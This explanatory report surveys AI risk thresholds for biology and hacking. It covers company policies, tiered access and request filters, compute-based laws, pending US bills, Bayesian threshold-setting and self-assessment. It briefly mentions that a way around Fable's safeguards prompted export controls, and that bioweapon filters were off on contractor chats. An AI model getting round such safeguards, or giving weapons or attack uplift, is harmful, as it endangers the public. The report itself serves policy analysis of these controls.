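Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy with capability thresholds for biology or hacking. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' wording on hacking as of January 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains the company's two biology levels, CB-1 and CB-2. The biology levels shown for the other two companies come from their 2025 policies.

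| Company | Lower biology level | Upper biology level | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | CB-2: could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | No formal level, but the policy covers models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| OpenAI | High: could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Critical: could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the laboratory work without people | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal, or finds and exploits serious flaws in many critical systems |
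| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low or medium resources enough uplift to add severe expected harm | None | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High thresholds concern people much like the STEM graduates in Righetti's model, who accounted for two thirds of the added risk. The two companies' higher thresholds are closer to his second scenario, in which AI helps people make viruses that today's experts cannot.

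Microsoft's hacking threshold concerns help for people with low to medium skill, while Amazon's concerns help for someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. A model that taught beginners what computer science students already know could reach Microsoft's threshold without reaching Amazon's. Meta instead defines its levels by outcomes, such as an automated attack on a well-defended network.

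The choice of baseline also affects whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 policy measures help with biological weapons against the tools people had in 2021. Amazon counts only help beyond what other public research and tools provide. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by two percentage points over the one before. No model would reach a five-point threshold when compared with its predecessor, but the third would when compared with a fixed baseline. A fixed baseline tracks the total danger, but it may lead a company to restrict help that people can easily get elsewhere.

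Anthropic first applied its stronger biology safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had shown that its model could meaningfully help a beginner make a weapon, but they could not rule it out. In August, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning level, which Google sets below its capability threshold to give itself time to prepare.

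The Active Site trial tested models from that summer and found no significant effect on whether novices completed the laboratory work, so the companies may have introduced the safeguards a little early. Erring on the side of caution was still sensible, because the results did not come out until 2026, and the companies would otherwise have had to hold back their models or release them without safeguards until then.

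By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model was still below CB-2.

### When a model reaches the top level

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking, the highest level in its policy. AISI said its tests on the simulated network Zero Energy supported the rating.

The public evidence covers less than OpenAI's definition does. The Astra models took over one hardened network that nobody was defending, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges. But it makes sense to apply the rating on incomplete evidence, because a company that waited until a model had broken into many real critical systems would be acting too late.

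OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November despite the rating. Under the 2025 policy, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because a thief or a careless employee could do damage with it even before release. OpenAI's original policy, from 2023, was stricter on paper because it barred the company from further developing a model that still rated Critical after safeguards.

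OpenAI has no level above Critical. If its next model were ten times as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, it would cross no new threshold, and OpenAI would have to judge without one whether Astra's safeguards were still good enough for the new model. Companies can avoid this problem by adding levels before they need them or by estimating risk on a continuous scale.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

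Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the clearest example of tiered access. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, whose safeguards are looser.

A separate program checks each request sent to Fable for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most Claude applications, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Opus 4.8 for hacking or Opus 5 for biology. Customers who build their own software on Fable have to set up this rerouting themselves. Security teams and life scientists whose work keeps triggering the filters can apply to a verification programme. By default, Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

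Rerouting makes a false alarm less harmful, since a student with an innocent question about bacteria still gets an answer. It also makes the safeguards depend on what the weaker model is allowed to do. The hacking campaigns Anthropic reported in September all used models less capable than Fable.

Anthropic treats some dual-use skills differently from others. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for security flaws, which helps programmers fix their own products. Anthropic's filters still block some harmless work because the company chose a wide safety margin while it improves them.

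On average, the safeguards seem to hinder scientists only slightly. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks. But an average over many sciences can hide a major hindrance to the few researchers who study viruses or toxins.

Anthropic has already had to correct filters that were too strict. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, but continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the blocked requests were innocent and the new filters caught as much misuse as the old ones, their targetedness, in Anderljung and Hazell's sense, rose almost sevenfold (1 ÷ 0.15). Targetedness would have stayed the same only if the new filters also missed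 85% of the misuse that the old ones caught.

No filter can separate all harmful biology from medicine, because the two often involve the same knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from a toxic part of snake venom. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

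Verification is supposed to solve this by checking the person as well as the request. But as with the rules on pathogens, a trusted insider would probably pass the check, and a thief can use a verified customer's account.

A government may judge a company's safeguards inadequate. In June 2026, a way around Fable's safeguards prompted export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both were available again by 1 July. The danger from a public model depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities, so a threshold based only on ability would have missed this problem.

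### Laws based on computing power

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is above the European Union's threshold and below California's.

| Rule | Trigger | Who judges | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
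|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data are mainly biological sequences | Developer reports to the Commerce Department | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| US control on model weights | 10^26 operations, except for open-weight models | Commerce Department | Licence to export the model's parameters | Issued January 2025, withdrawn that May |
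| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Developer notifies the European Commission, which can add or exempt models | Risk assessment, safety tests, security and incident reports | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Developer | Published safety policy and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Developer | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

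No law still in force forbids a developer to train or release a model just because it crosses a threshold. The laws mainly require the developer to assess the danger and disclose it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on this approach, in which companies write and publish safety policies. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Later amendments brought the law close to California's.

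The state laws also define the catastrophes that companies must plan for. In California, these involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an early federal draft did not include the single-incident condition. The condition makes a big difference for hacking. If criminals used one model to carry out a thousand separate thefts of $10 million each, they would steal $10 billion in total, but no single theft would reach the $1 billion threshold.

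The control on model weights would have applied to the most powerful closed models. A foreign buyer who gets a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. The rule exempted open-weight models, because anyone could already download them, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. Its threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved, much as Goodman and colleagues wanted the limit on computer exports to rise with the speed of computers the government could not control. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, citing the burden on American companies and the effect on relations with allies.

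### What computing power misses

Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Compute is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine closely, which is how Koessler and colleagues would use it. It is a poor measure of danger in at least three situations.

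Specialised models can be dangerous in a narrow field without being large. ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's protein-design model, took about 10^24 operations to train, one hundredth of California's threshold. The 2023 order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data would have covered it, but a developer could have avoided that threshold by mixing in enough ordinary text.

A developer can also improve a model after training, or a user can run it for longer. AISI found that letting a model use ten times as many tokens raised its progress on a simulated attack by up to 59%, though none of that extra computing counts towards a training threshold.

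Finally, a fixed line becomes less useful as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous ability at first needs 10^26 operations of training, and this requirement falls at the same rate. A developer could then train a model with the ability below the EU's line of 10^25 after log 10 ÷ log 13 ≈ 0.9 years, or about 11 months, and below the 2023 order's biological line of 10^23 after about two years and eight months.

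This probably understates how long fixed thresholds last, because Epoch's figure measures the price of using AI, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies cut their margins. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Epoch researchers, estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance fell by nearly two thirds a year. If it fell threefold each year, the compute needed for the ability would stay above the EU's threshold for about 25 months and above the biological threshold for more than six years. Even at this slower rate, a threshold would be out of date within a few years if nobody revised it.

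The price of use matters in its own right for hacking, because the customer pays for the skill each time they use it. If that price keeps falling 13-fold a year, the $168 run that took over Zero Energy would cost $13 in December 2027 and about $1 in December 2028.

Compute thresholds also become too strict as more models exceed them. When European lawmakers agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023, very few models exceeded it, but Epoch had counted more than 30 by mid-2025. A regulator who lowers the threshold to cover dangerous models trained with less compute also covers many more harmless ones.

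Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes one way to reduce that burden. Its rules would apply to a developer only if it trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either had over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt universities and start-ups, but also a small company with a very dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing needed for dangerous models may fall, and says a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

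### Three bills before Congress

Congress is considering three proposals that would rely more on testing. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ over who does the testing and how much the government decides beforehand:

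| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy (discussion draft) | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Rule for release | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval | No binding federal standards |

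The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before public release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, and the government could limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. The act is the only one with a sponsor from each party.

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with support from both parties, set requirements that varied with the developer's size, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* explains. None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws.

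Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If the price of a given ability fell 13-fold each year, it would drop to about one forty-seventh of its starting level in that time. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, which would help with a sudden danger but not with the routine testing of new models. All three proposals will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

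The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that requiring tests before release has force only to the extent that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can keep up with new models. It suggests that, with only about five leading developers, relying on government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. The workload would still be considerable. Developers released four leading models during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. At that rate, they would release 26 a year, and if each review took six weeks, CAISI would have three under way at any time.

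The White House has reached a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the companies will hire external safety auditors by the end of December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. External auditors can find mistakes that a company's own staff overlook, but they have a reason to be lenient if they depend on the company for their fee. The agreement is not binding, so a company that got a bad audit could still release its model.

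### Better places to draw the line

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu and colleagues (2025) drew on scientists' long experience with risky experiments. They argued that evaluators should test biological models before release, giving priority to abilities that could lead to a pandemic, such as making it much easier to recreate an extinct virus or design a dangerous new one. This would flag a small model with a dangerous skill but not a large one that only helps with, say, crop yields.

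Testing what a model can do is much harder than counting the operations used to train it. A biological model may propose a design that looks dangerous but does not work, and finding out could require making the organism. Evaluators can use harmless stand-ins, but they then have to judge how well success with a stand-in predicts success with the dangerous organism.

Policymakers also need to decide what to do once a model passes such a test. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Lee and five colleagues at RAND (2026) find that governments have no way of tying safeguards to particular advances in biological AI tools. Their "if-then" plan pairs specific dangerous capabilities with policy responses and includes steps officials can take in advance.

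The response can fall to someone other than the AI developer. Suppose a tool could disguise dangerous DNA well enough to get it past most suppliers' screening. If thousands of people had already downloaded the tool, restricting it might be hopeless, but suppliers could improve their screening. Agreeing on the response early matters because better screening software takes time to build, and a government in a crisis may simply use whatever powers it already has.

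Jackson and colleagues would base the threshold for hacking on estimated risk, using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. Analysts break a threat into steps, estimate each step's probability from tests, incident reports and expert judgement, and revise the estimates when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money.

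A simplified example shows how it turns a test result into a decision. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that a new model gives criminals serious help. The yearly chance of a major attack is 5% if it does and 1% if it doesn't, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. The model then passes a hacking test, as do 90% of models that give serious help and 30% of those that don't. This raises the chance that it gives serious help to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 43%, and the yearly chance of a major attack to 2.7%. A regulator that had set the limit at 2.5% would restrict the model, even though the chance that it gives serious help is still below 50%.

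This method requires people to write down how much a test result should change their minds, but the answer depends heavily on guesses. If 60% of unhelpful models passed the same test, the yearly chance would rise only to about 2.1% and the regulator would do nothing. People can base estimates for phishing on many real attacks, but nobody has comparable data for a deliberate epidemic, so the same diagram would give much less reliable answers there.

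### Companies marking their own work

An AI company usually chooses the tests, judges the results and decides whether its own model has reached a threshold. The tests of Mythos 5.2 show how much that decision depends on judgement. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Most participants said that without AI they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

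The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, but complains that it is unclear what result would have been high enough. He is right to want an answer beforehand. The graders' estimates for Mythos 5, on a crop disease problem, were 40 to 95 days, so the older model would have exceeded a 30-day threshold while the newer one would not. The models were given different tasks, so Anthropic would have to specify the task in advance as well as the number of days.

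Fixed tests also have drawbacks, since developers can train for them and models soon outgrow them. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes how much the CB-2 decision depends on exercises with human participants. Such exercises are slow and use small groups, but they are closer to real work than a quiz. A reasonable compromise would be for Anthropic to state in advance which combination of results would cross the threshold, and to explain any exception.

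Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from the last four months. The May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger better, shortly before Anthropic published its results for Mythos 5. The change may well have been an improvement, since early thresholds were rough guesses, but outsiders would trust it more if someone outside the company had to approve it.

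Even after a company decides that a model needs safeguards, they may not be running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outside inspector might have noticed sooner. But the public knows about the failure because Anthropic disclosed it in its risk report, and harsh penalties could discourage companies from reporting their mistakes.

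### Open-weight models and other countries

Even a well-chosen threshold does little if people can get the same ability from a model that nobody controls. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a closed model's safeguards may delay misuse only briefly.

A delay of months can still be worthwhile. In Righetti's main scenario, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, so a safeguard that delayed all of AI's help to attackers by six months would avoid about 6,000 expected deaths. The real benefit would be smaller, since no safeguard stops everyone. The delay is more valuable if someone uses it to improve DNA screening or repair software. Otherwise, it only postpones the danger. Developers can also test an open-weight model before they publish it and leave dangerous material out of its training data, although users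 can add some of it back.

Competition also weakens companies' resolve. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is reasonable if the rival's model makes OpenAI's safeguards useless, but it lets the least careful developer influence what the others do.

An international agreement could in principle bind them all, but James Lewis thinks this is unrealistic at present (*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, 2026). He argues that governments need a shared fear, as the Americans and Soviets had after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a shared belief that they must act on it. China has expressed concern about AI weapons but seems to think it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's position is unclear. An agreement without China would have limited value, and adding more countries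 would make one harder to reach. Biology is especially difficult because the equipment has so many peaceful uses, including in breweries, which negotiators once considered restricting.

Lewis also doubts that AI changes the danger much, because he thinks biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable, and may infect the attacker. His claim that they are easy to make conflicts with much of the history of weapons programmes. The risk of infection gives governments good reason to hold back, but it would not deter everyone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

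Lewis is more convincing about the politics. Governments can require DNA screening or test AI models at home without a treaty, but they cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a dangerous model. He recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A limit on training compute would invite the same tactic, because countries with the most computing power would give up the most, while those with less could catch up without exceeding the limit.
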